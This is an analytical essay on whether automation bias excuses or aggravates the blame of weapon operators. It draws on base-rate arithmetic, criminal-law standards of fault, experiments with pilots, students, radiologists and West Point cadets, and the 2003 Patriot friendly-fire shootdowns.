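# Automation bias and the blame of weapon operators: does deferring to the machine excuse or aggravate fault?

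## What automation bias is, and how a bias could excuse or aggravate fault

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, or despite evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists have studied it for decades, often in pilots. It matters for weapons because many of them leave the operator (the person who approves, supervises or can stop an engagement) with little to do except accept or reject the software's recommendation.

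Suppose such an operator sits at an air-defence console. The software has labelled an incoming track an enemy missile, and the operator has about a minute to accept or reject the label. The operator accepts it, the battery fires, and the track turns out to have been a friendly aircraft. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, describes a US Patriot missile crew in nearly this position in March 2003, when it shot down a British aircraft and killed both of the crew on board.

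One view is that the operator deserves little or no blame. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If so, most competent people in the operator's position would have made the same error. The opposite view is that the bias can make the operator more blameworthy, because armed forces know about it and can warn their personnel. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a Political Declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). An operator who made this error after instructors had warned about it seems more at fault than one who had never heard of it.

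Whether automation bias excuses or aggravates fault depends on how far a warned operator can resist it. If training does nothing, the warning can hardly count against the operator, but if training works well, "anyone would have done it" becomes a weak excuse. Experiments on whether training works have had mixed results.

### The terms

Definitions of automation bias differ slightly in scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more broadly as over-reliance on an automated system, and treats favouring the system against contrary evidence as the severe form. Coco includes contrary information that the operator did not have but could have found by looking. The broader definition covers both an operator who never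 checked and one who checked, saw a reason for doubt and fired anyway, and it is hard to believe that they deserve the same blame.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because the person assumes it is working correctly. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and they think attention also explains much of automation bias. The two differ partly in timing, which matters for blame, because bias shows in the decision itself while complacency can set in hours earlier, on a quiet shift. An operator who was complacent earlier may do everything possible in the final minute and still not know the airspace well enough to notice that the label looks odd.

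Over-trust leads to two sorts of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, and an omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. In law, an omission is a failure to act where one had a duty to, so with weapons, a legal omission may not be an omission error in the psychologist's sense. A system with a person in the loop fires only if the person approves, while one with a person on the loop fires unless the person stops it. An on-the-loop operator who lets a wrong engagement run has followed a wrong recommendation without touching a control, which fits the psychologist's commission error better than the omission error. Coco notes that the Patriot can work in either mode, and that the operator can still abort after launch in both. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point to research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action even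 when the outcome was the same. So the operating mode could change how guilty an operator looks for the same deference.

Algorithm aversion, or undertrust, is the opposite failure, in which operators reject a correct automated recommendation. This can also be fatal. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the combat system of the USS Vincennes had correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner in 1988, but the crew overrode it. Any rule that blames operators for deferring to a machine must account for such cases, because operators can most easily avoid that blame by no longer trusting the machine.

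The same terms apply to AI decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias with both AI tools and older automation, and says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

### When following the machine is reasonable

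Following an instrument that is usually right is sensible, and armed forces buy these systems in order to rely on them, so deference is not a fault in itself. Whether it is sensible on a given occasion depends on the base rate as well as the machine's accuracy. The base rate is the proportion of hostile tracks among all the tracks the machine detects.

Take an invented system that flags 90% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of friendly ones, and show it 10,000 tracks.

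| Hostile tracks in 10,000 | Hostile tracks flagged | Friendly tracks flagged | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (1 in 100) | 90 | 198 | 90 / 288, about 31% |
| 5,000 (half) | 4,500 | 100 | 4,500 / 4,600, about 98% |

This is Bayes' theorem in whole numbers. For a base rate *b*, the chance that a flagged track is hostile is 0.90*b* / (0.90*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*)). A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 45, which is 0.90 divided by 0.02. Odds of 1 to 99 become 45 to 99, which is still worse than even, while even odds become 45 to 1.

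An operator who fires at every track the machine flags hits more than two friendly aircraft for each hostile one when 1 track in 100 is hostile. When half the tracks are hostile, the operator hits one friendly aircraft for every 45 hostile ones. The same operator's deference to the same machine is therefore reasonable in the second setting but not in the first.

The probability needed to justify firing depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Firing at a 31% chance of a missile minimizes expected harm if letting a missile through is more than about 2.2 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. That ratio is not absurd for a battery that protects a city. But it justifies firing only if there is no time to find out more. An operator with most of a minute left should look for other evidence first.

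In a real war, the share of enemies can be far lower than 1 in 100. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq campaign. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1. Given nine missiles and 41,000 aircraft, the invented system would flag about 8 of the missiles and 820 of the aircraft, so a flag would be right about 1% of the time. For a flag to be right half the time, the system could mislabel no more than one friendly aircraft in about 5,000. These figures only illustrate how fast the value of a flag falls, since a sortie is not a track and the 90% and 2% rates are not meant to be the Patriot's. The Patriot's operators had learned to trust the software under a largely automatic protocol,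 a design that the Defense Science Board thought right for heavy missile attacks. Their training suited conditions roughly like those in the second row of the table, but the conditions they fought in were more extreme than those in the first row.

Even careful people are bad at this arithmetic. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the standard medical example: a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers, yet only about 7% of women who test positive once have the disease, and physicians often mistake the first figure for the second. This error, called base-rate neglect, differs from automation bias, but it can also lead people to wrongly accept a machine's output. In the paper's small experiment, with 46 participants, a diagnostic tool that had seen too many cases of a rare disease in training made participants' neglect of base rates worse.

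How well operators rely on a system also depends on which accuracy figures they are given. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 participants steer simulated drones while an imperfect detector flagged threats. Some participants learned the detector's hit rate and correct-rejection rate, the same kind of figure as "flags 90% of hostile tracks". They relied on the detector less appropriately, and scored lower, than participants who learned how often its alarms and silences were right, or how often it was right overall. An operator whose briefing contained only the first kind of figure could over-trust the machine even while thinking carefully.

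Many researchers measure over-reliance by outcomes, without accounting for the base rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition doesn't separate what users believe about the system's accuracy from how they act on that belief in a given case. They propose measuring how often users follow the machine when their own judgement differs from the machine's. Users over-rely if they do so more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. The framework also counts a separate loss for users who follow the machine about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

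For assigning blame, comparing the operator with a rational decision-maker is clearly better than scoring by outcome. When half the tracks are hostile, outcome scoring counts an operator who accepts every flag as over-relying 100 times in 4,600, though the flags alone gave no reason to do anything else. An operator who fires blindly when only 1 track in 100 is hostile, and happens to hit a real missile, is scored as correct. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin score by outcome, counting it as automation bias when a participant follows wrong advice. But they avoid much of the problem by using only the rounds in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, and so had the means to catch wrong advice.

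Guo and colleagues' distinction also bears on who is at fault. A false belief about how often the system is right may come from a lack of information that a trainer or manufacturer could have supplied. Failing to act on a correct belief looks more like the operator's own lapse, although the display's design can also contribute.

### Excuse, mitigation and three senses of "aggravate"

An excuse is a fact that removes blame for a wrong act without making the act right. An operator who kills a friendly crew after the system flags it as hostile with 98% confidence does not obviously need an excuse, because the operator acted reasonably and was unlucky. An operator who fires on a 31% flag without checking further does need an excuse. Mitigation is a weaker plea that reduces blame or punishment without removing it entirely, while aggravation increases blame or punishment.

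Someone who offers automation bias as an excuse might mean that most people would have done the same, or that this person could not have done otherwise. The first is the weaker excuse, since most people might also skip a tedious checklist. The second is better but hard to show, because the experiments find a tendency across groups, which is compatible with any one member resisting it. Mitigation requires less than a full excuse. A wrong answer is easier to understand when the operator has a minute to decide, is under the stress of combat, or serves in a military hierarchy where, as Coco observes, people may hesitate to contradict an expensive machine. But the more reliable a system is, the more its users tend to over-trust it. A long record of correct identifications therefore gives the operator a good reason to defer and also strengthens the bias, and it may be impossible to tell from outside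 which one led the operator to defer.

Criminal blame depends largely on the mental element, the state of mind that a crime requires. Intent means, roughly, aiming at a result or knowing that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness is going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. An operator who honestly believes a wrong label has made a mistake of fact, which on Coco's analysis will usually rule out intent. Any remaining liability depends on the crime and the legal system.

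Against that background, "automation bias aggravates the fault" can mean three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Awareness of the risk can turn negligence into recklessness. An operator who thinks "this could be one of ours" and fires has done something worse than one who never had the thought. It is doubtful that training supplies that awareness. A course on automation bias teaches that operators in general trust machines too much, but recklessness requires awareness of a risk in what one is doing now, which the bias tends to prevent. Coco concludes that an operator who makes a mistake because of the bias may not be reckless at all, unless the legal system counts inadvertent risk-taking as reckless. A prosecutor would also have to prove what the operator was thinking during a single minute.

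Expertise can also aggravate fault by raising the standard of care. An operator can then be at fault without having noticed any risk, and the training record becomes evidence. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a pattern for US criminal law, negligence depends on whether the failure to perceive a risk was a gross deviation from the care of a reasonable person "in the actor's situation", considering "the circumstances known to him". How the system tends to fail is plausibly one of those circumstances for a trained operator. If so, missing a warning sign might be criminal for that operator but forgivable for a novice. This is an inference, since the test does not mention expertise. Having only a minute to decide is also a circumstance known to the operator, and it weighs against finding fault.

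Aggravating fault can also mean a heavier sentence for the same offence. If two operators were guilty of the same negligent killing, the one with the training would get the longer sentence. Coco suggests that if legislators created a negligence-based crime for automated weapons, it could carry lower sentences than intentional crimes do. But that compares one offence with another, so a judge could accept it and still sentence a trained operator more heavily than an untrained one for the same negligent offence.

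## Experiments on pilots and cadets: how far people can resist

The first evidence on how far people can resist a wrong recommendation came from aviation. By the 1990s computers had taken over much of aircraft navigation and fault detection, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who collaborated on research for NASA, began to study the errors that came with this automation.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

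Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put professional pilots in a flight simulator and made the automation fail at certain points. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one of these failures, a false engine fire alert on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

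The pilots' own answers show that they knew and agreed with the rule they broke, and they had been reminded of it shortly before. They therefore cannot defend shutting down the engine on thin evidence as a precaution. That defence might otherwise be sensible, because an airliner can fly without the engine after a false alarm, while a real fire can destroy the aircraft.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that some pilots in these simulations "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and gave them as their reason for shutting down the engine, although none had been present. Mosier thinks experience can mislead pilots in this situation by encouraging them to see what usually goes with a fire warning. A weapon operator who made the same mistake could honestly describe to an investigator evidence that was never on the screen.

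These flights could not show how much of the error came from the automation, because the pilots were not directly compared with others who flew without it. Aviation Today briefly mentions an experiment by other researchers that suggested the equipment was a cause. In that experiment, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

### Students with and without an aid

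In a 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew a simple simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced when to press a button. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction six times, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA.

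Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. The group with the aid also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one of the 40 or so students in that group resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% obeyed every one.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. By these figures, a worse aid that people relied on to the same degree would do more good than harm as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is plainly false for weapons, but it shows why an armed force might reasonably want such an aid even knowing about the bias.

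In the terms that Guo and colleagues use, the students were too pessimistic about the aid's accuracy and still deferred to it too much. They guessed that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Better accuracy figures in a briefing would probably not have helped. However, the students gave these estimates after the last flight, when they had already seen the aid make errors, and they may have trusted it more at the start.

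According to Aviation Today, Skitka and Mosier explain automation bias by people's tendency to avoid effort, to work less hard when they share a task, and to treat the computer as an authority. The questionnaires give some support to the second explanation. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered after making the errors, so they may have been looking for a way to explain them.

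The main weakness of this experiment as evidence about soldiers is that the students had nothing at stake except course credit, so their 65% error rate may partly reflect how little they cared. Their training was also limited to instructions and two five-minute practice runs.

### Warnings and orders to check

Skitka's report also tests whether instructions help. This experiment had 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they *must*. They told a third group that they must check, and also explained automation bias to them, including omission and commission errors and how to prevent both. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

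Students told only that they could check obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions (64%). Students ordered to check obeyed 3.31 (55%), which was not a statistically significant improvement. Students told about the bias obeyed 2.59 (43%), significantly fewer than either other group. Neither the "Verify" label nor a second crew member made a difference. Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. Skitka and co-authors reported the same pattern when they published the crew experiment in 2000.

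A short explanation therefore removed about a third of the commission errors. That is a large effect for so little effort, but the students flew immediately afterwards, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. Understandably, the explanation did not reduce omission errors. A wrong instruction on the screen can remind people of what they were told, but nothing prompts them to remember it when the machine gives no alert.

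Reviewers have tended to read such results pessimistically. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a paper on software that alerts doctors to prescribing errors, lists training about the bias, prompts to verify and exposure to automation failures among measures that have had "little success". Parasuraman and Manzey were equally pessimistic about training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita are more hopeful that training, design and processes can mitigate the bias. The two positions are compatible, because no training has eliminated the bias but Skitka's warning did mitigate it. For judging an operator, a fall from 64% to 43% is too large to dismiss, but it leaves too many errors to treat resistance as the normal result of a warning.

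Some of the students may have ignored the order to check, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes another possible reason it had so little effect. Participants in some experiments opened information sufficient to show that the automation was wrong and still made the error, which the paper calls "looking-but-not-seeing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* defines weak automation bias as following the machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and strong automation bias as following it while aware of such evidence. Someone who looked at the evidence but failed to take it in fits neither definition well, which makes the distinction harder to apply.

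Even so, people who check more make fewer errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports this for commission errors, and Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found that how intensively people verified an AI's advice when screening job applicants affected the quality of their decisions. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reached a similar view after reviewing 35 studies from the previous ten years. They also found that explanations of an AI system's reasoning, which designers often hope will help users spot mistakes, may make the system more acceptable to users but are often insufficient to reduce the bias or improve decisions. They recommend explanations that push users to verify the output independently.

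### Accountability

If the students were careless because nothing was at stake, accountability should help. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance. But Wilkins adds that it is unclear whether the older research applies to people working with today's automation.

The experiment with professional pilots gave a less encouraging result. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on the pilots and found no significant effect on their performance. The researchers later examined the pilots' own reports and found that those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation had checked it more often and made fewer errors.

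This second finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers made the comparison after the fact. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without either causing the other. The first finding does not rule out a modest effect. A plausible explanation for the difference between pilots and students is that professional pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand adds little, whereas students begin with no responsibility. If so, the threat of punishment might have little effect on a soldier who already feels responsible, and more on one who regards the decision as the machine's.

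### Experience, reliability and time

Expertise protects people somewhat. The clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

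| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still rated most of the mammograms incorrectly. When the suggestion was right, the three groups hardly differed (middle column). An employer who watched them work only with correct suggestions would have had almost no way to tell who could catch errors, and the same may be true of an armed force that certifies its operators on routine exercises.

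*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a much lower figure from a study of a computerized diagnostic system, in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. The 6% appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the computer was right, whereas the radiologists' figures cover only cases with wrong suggestions. The 6% also counts only clinicians who had already reached the correct answer themselves, while the radiologists' figures include mammograms that they would have misread without help.

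Reliability makes the bias worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid of constantly high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that a better system will make fewer errors but that its users will be even less able to detect those that remain. The aid used by Skitka's students went wrong on 12% of events, and the suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong in 30% of cases after the first ten. An armed force would presumably want a more accurate system than either before fielding it, so these experiments may understate how often operators would follow its rare mistakes.

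The amount of work left to the person also matters, but the findings are mixed. Competing manual tasks encourage complacency, yet Coco reports research showing that the less people have to do in a partly automated process, the more they trust the machine, whether they are in the loop or on the loop. People who rarely perform a task by hand may also lose the skill to do it, and then have less to check the machine against. An operator who mostly watches a screen but occasionally has far too much to do, roughly as in air defence, could be affected by both too little work and too much.

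Time is probably the factor that matters most for weapons. Mosier describes a later experiment in which pilots had to diagnose a problem from indicators that sometimes contradicted each other. They responded sensibly, taking longer, looking at more information and double-checking it. Pilots did much worse with the false fire warning, so this result shows that they do not always accept the first thing they see on a display. But when the researchers pressed them for a quick diagnosis, they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. An operator's ability to resist a wrong recommendation therefore depends partly on how much time the system and the situation allow.

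### The West Point experiment

Nearly all of this evidence concerns civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets taking it, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 236 (45%) completed the survey.

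The civilians came from an earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the automation bias curve* (2024), which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the full sample, automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

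Both groups looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they classified ten more aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The last five were harder and showed less of the aircraft. After each answer, participants usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

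Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds. In those rounds, cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Estimates from the paper's statistical model are about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The figures differ because they are based on different sets of trials. According to the paper, the model uses only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. The lower percentages appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The design supports this reading. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of such trials is about 524 for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The paper's totals are 516 and 1,592. If the advice was wrong in half of them, the two sets of figures agree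 closely.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times participants followed wrong AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of the trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share if half of those trials had wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures better measure the ability to resist, because people can follow wrong advice only in trials where the advice is wrong. By that measure, the cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve and the civilians nearly one in five. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's estimate is 4.4% to 12.1%. The civilians' interval, 15.0% to 21.3%, does not overlap with it.

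Kahn and colleagues had also expected the cadets to show less algorithm aversion, but the rates were almost identical, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians. Taken at face value, this means that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from over-trust did not reduce under-trust.

These aversion figures seem implausibly high, however. If the advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 trials, they rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89%. The same calculation gives 90% for the civilians. The count probably includes trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore provides little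 evidence of how often either group wrongly distrusted the AI.

The experiment also may not have measured a reaction to *automation* at all. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials when the adviser was an AI and 6.1% when it was a human analyst. For civilians, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the difference across the full sample of 9,000 was. Much of what the paper counts as automation bias in these two groups may be a willingness to take advice.

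The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser labeled extensively tested (8.5%) as for one labeled still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians treated the two almost alike. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and given what the cadets knew, it was. In the experiment, however, both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the label was no guide to accuracy. Cadets who relied on it were doing what a good training course would teach, but operators can calibrate their trust only as well as their information allows.

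### Why the cadets did better

The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI explain the result, but concedes that it cannot prove this. Selection is an obvious alternative explanation, since West Point chooses its students, and those who agree to take a survey for a trivial reward may be more conscientious than the rest. The groups also differed in ways that matching by age and university attendance did not remove. Of the cadets, 72% were men and 59% had studied science or engineering, compared with 43% and 36% of the civilians. The civilians also came from nine countries.

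After adjustment for age, sex, trust in AI, background in AI and accuracy in the practice rounds, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower. None of the other factors, including background in AI, had a significant effect. This counts against the suggestion that AI education made the difference, since people who knew more about AI would then be expected to do better within each group. The measure of AI background was crude, with only two quiz questions to test knowledge, so it may have missed a real effect. But the experiment does not directly support the idea that a course on AI would bring civilians' error rate down to that of cadets.

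In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback, the cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. Following an adviser is sensible for someone who is guessing, and calling it a bias seems unfair. But wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably in that position more often. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer about 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians about 35%. On either reading, skill at recognizing aircraft probably matters a great deal because it gives an operator a basis for questioning the machine's label, even though the model showed no separate effect of practice accuracy.

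The civilians took their survey in 2022, three years before the other group. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful because many people began to use AI chatbots in the meantime. It is hard to say whether that experience would have made the civilians more or less trusting.

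The experiment also differs from an operator's work in ways that probably make both groups look more resistant to automation bias than they are. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the survey reminded them of it before they made a final choice. An operator at an air-defence console usually sees the machine's label first, and so may never form an independent view. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and highly reliable systems produce more bias. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives were at stake. The experiment also could not test omission errors, which Skitka's warning failed to reduce, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers.

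The experiments show that some people resist automation bias better than others and that this ability can improve, though no group came close to zero errors. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias to participants reduced commission errors. Experienced radiologists caught more bad suggestions than novices, and cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Only Skitka's experiment isolates the effect of a warning, and its participants were students.

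Even a low error rate leads to mistakes if people meet enough wrong recommendations. If a cadet has an 8.3% chance of following each one, and the chances are independent, the probability of following at least one out of ten is about 58%. Some people are more careful than others, so real errors would cluster among the less careful. But a single failure would still be poor evidence that an operator was less careful than the average cadet.

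## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

Skitka's students made fewer errors after someone explained automation bias to them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the US Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the system and fire early. A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky for the crew. During the invasion, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

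### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry into the loss of the British aircraft. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. It was at about 18,000 feet, following the published speeds and heights, and had just begun to descend.

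The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado. The computer classified objects by how they flew and other characteristics, such as whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, and its descent fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

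Both the battery and the Tornado had IFF problems. The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The RAF board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete loss of power would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying nearby.

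The IFF query was a weak check on the computer's label because the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track. One fault in the aircraft produced both the wrong label and its apparent confirmation. The crew would have needed to understand the classification rules well to notice that they were counting the same evidence twice, and their training did not encourage this. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that the Army's own board of inquiry criticized the training for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking.

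The crew could also have waited to fire. The RAF board found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and engage early, and their exercises had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. Waiting would also have risked their lives if the computer's classification was right.

This crew therefore probably showed neither weak nor strong automation bias. They had access to almost no contrary evidence, and nothing in the findings suggests that they were aware of any. They had little other information, and they deferred to the computer because the Army had told them to.

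Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, puts most of the responsibility on the Army. He says the Army congratulated itself on the Patriot's performance against Iraqi missiles in 1991, became complacent and trusted the system's automatic mode too much. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. He had warned of this in a 1992 paper, which a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley's account vindicates his own warning, so it calls for some caution, but the RAF board also listed the crew's training and the Patriot's firing doctrine among the causes.

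The RAF board criticized the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft and the instructions to pilots about flying without IFF. It did not fault the Patriot crew, who had followed those rules. The UK defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). The Ministry of Defence's summary mentions no punishment, and an RAF board could not have disciplined American soldiers.

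### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

Patriot units mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down during 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. The second rate is much higher because there were so few real missiles to shoot at, and it is closer to what a crew needs to know when deciding whether to fire.

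Even 9 right out of 11 may overstate the labels' accuracy, because it leaves out any false tracks that crews recognized in time. The Defense Science Board points out that with some 60 Patriot units deployed, there may have been millions of occasions on which a unit could observe a friendly aircraft. If each of 60 units had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, that would make about 2.5 million observations. An error with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each observation would then be expected two or three times.

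The base rate was probably even lower for anti-radiation missiles, which is how the system labeled the Tornado. The Defense Science Board does not mention any Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation label in the campaign was false, however good the software was. The crew could not have known this in the first days of the war. Their commanders could better estimate the base rate because they knew roughly how many aircraft the coalition would fly and had intelligence on what Iraq could fire back.

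The RAF board in effect criticised the software for ignoring the base rate. The programmers had based its criteria on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria very broad. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria would have built some knowledge of the enemy into the software's classification, instead of relying on a crew to supply it in under a minute.

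None of this shows that Patriot crews should have distrusted the system in general. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The system could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

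Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's control station, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so the interceptor's own seeker homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* lists his death among the cases that the Defense Science Board examined.

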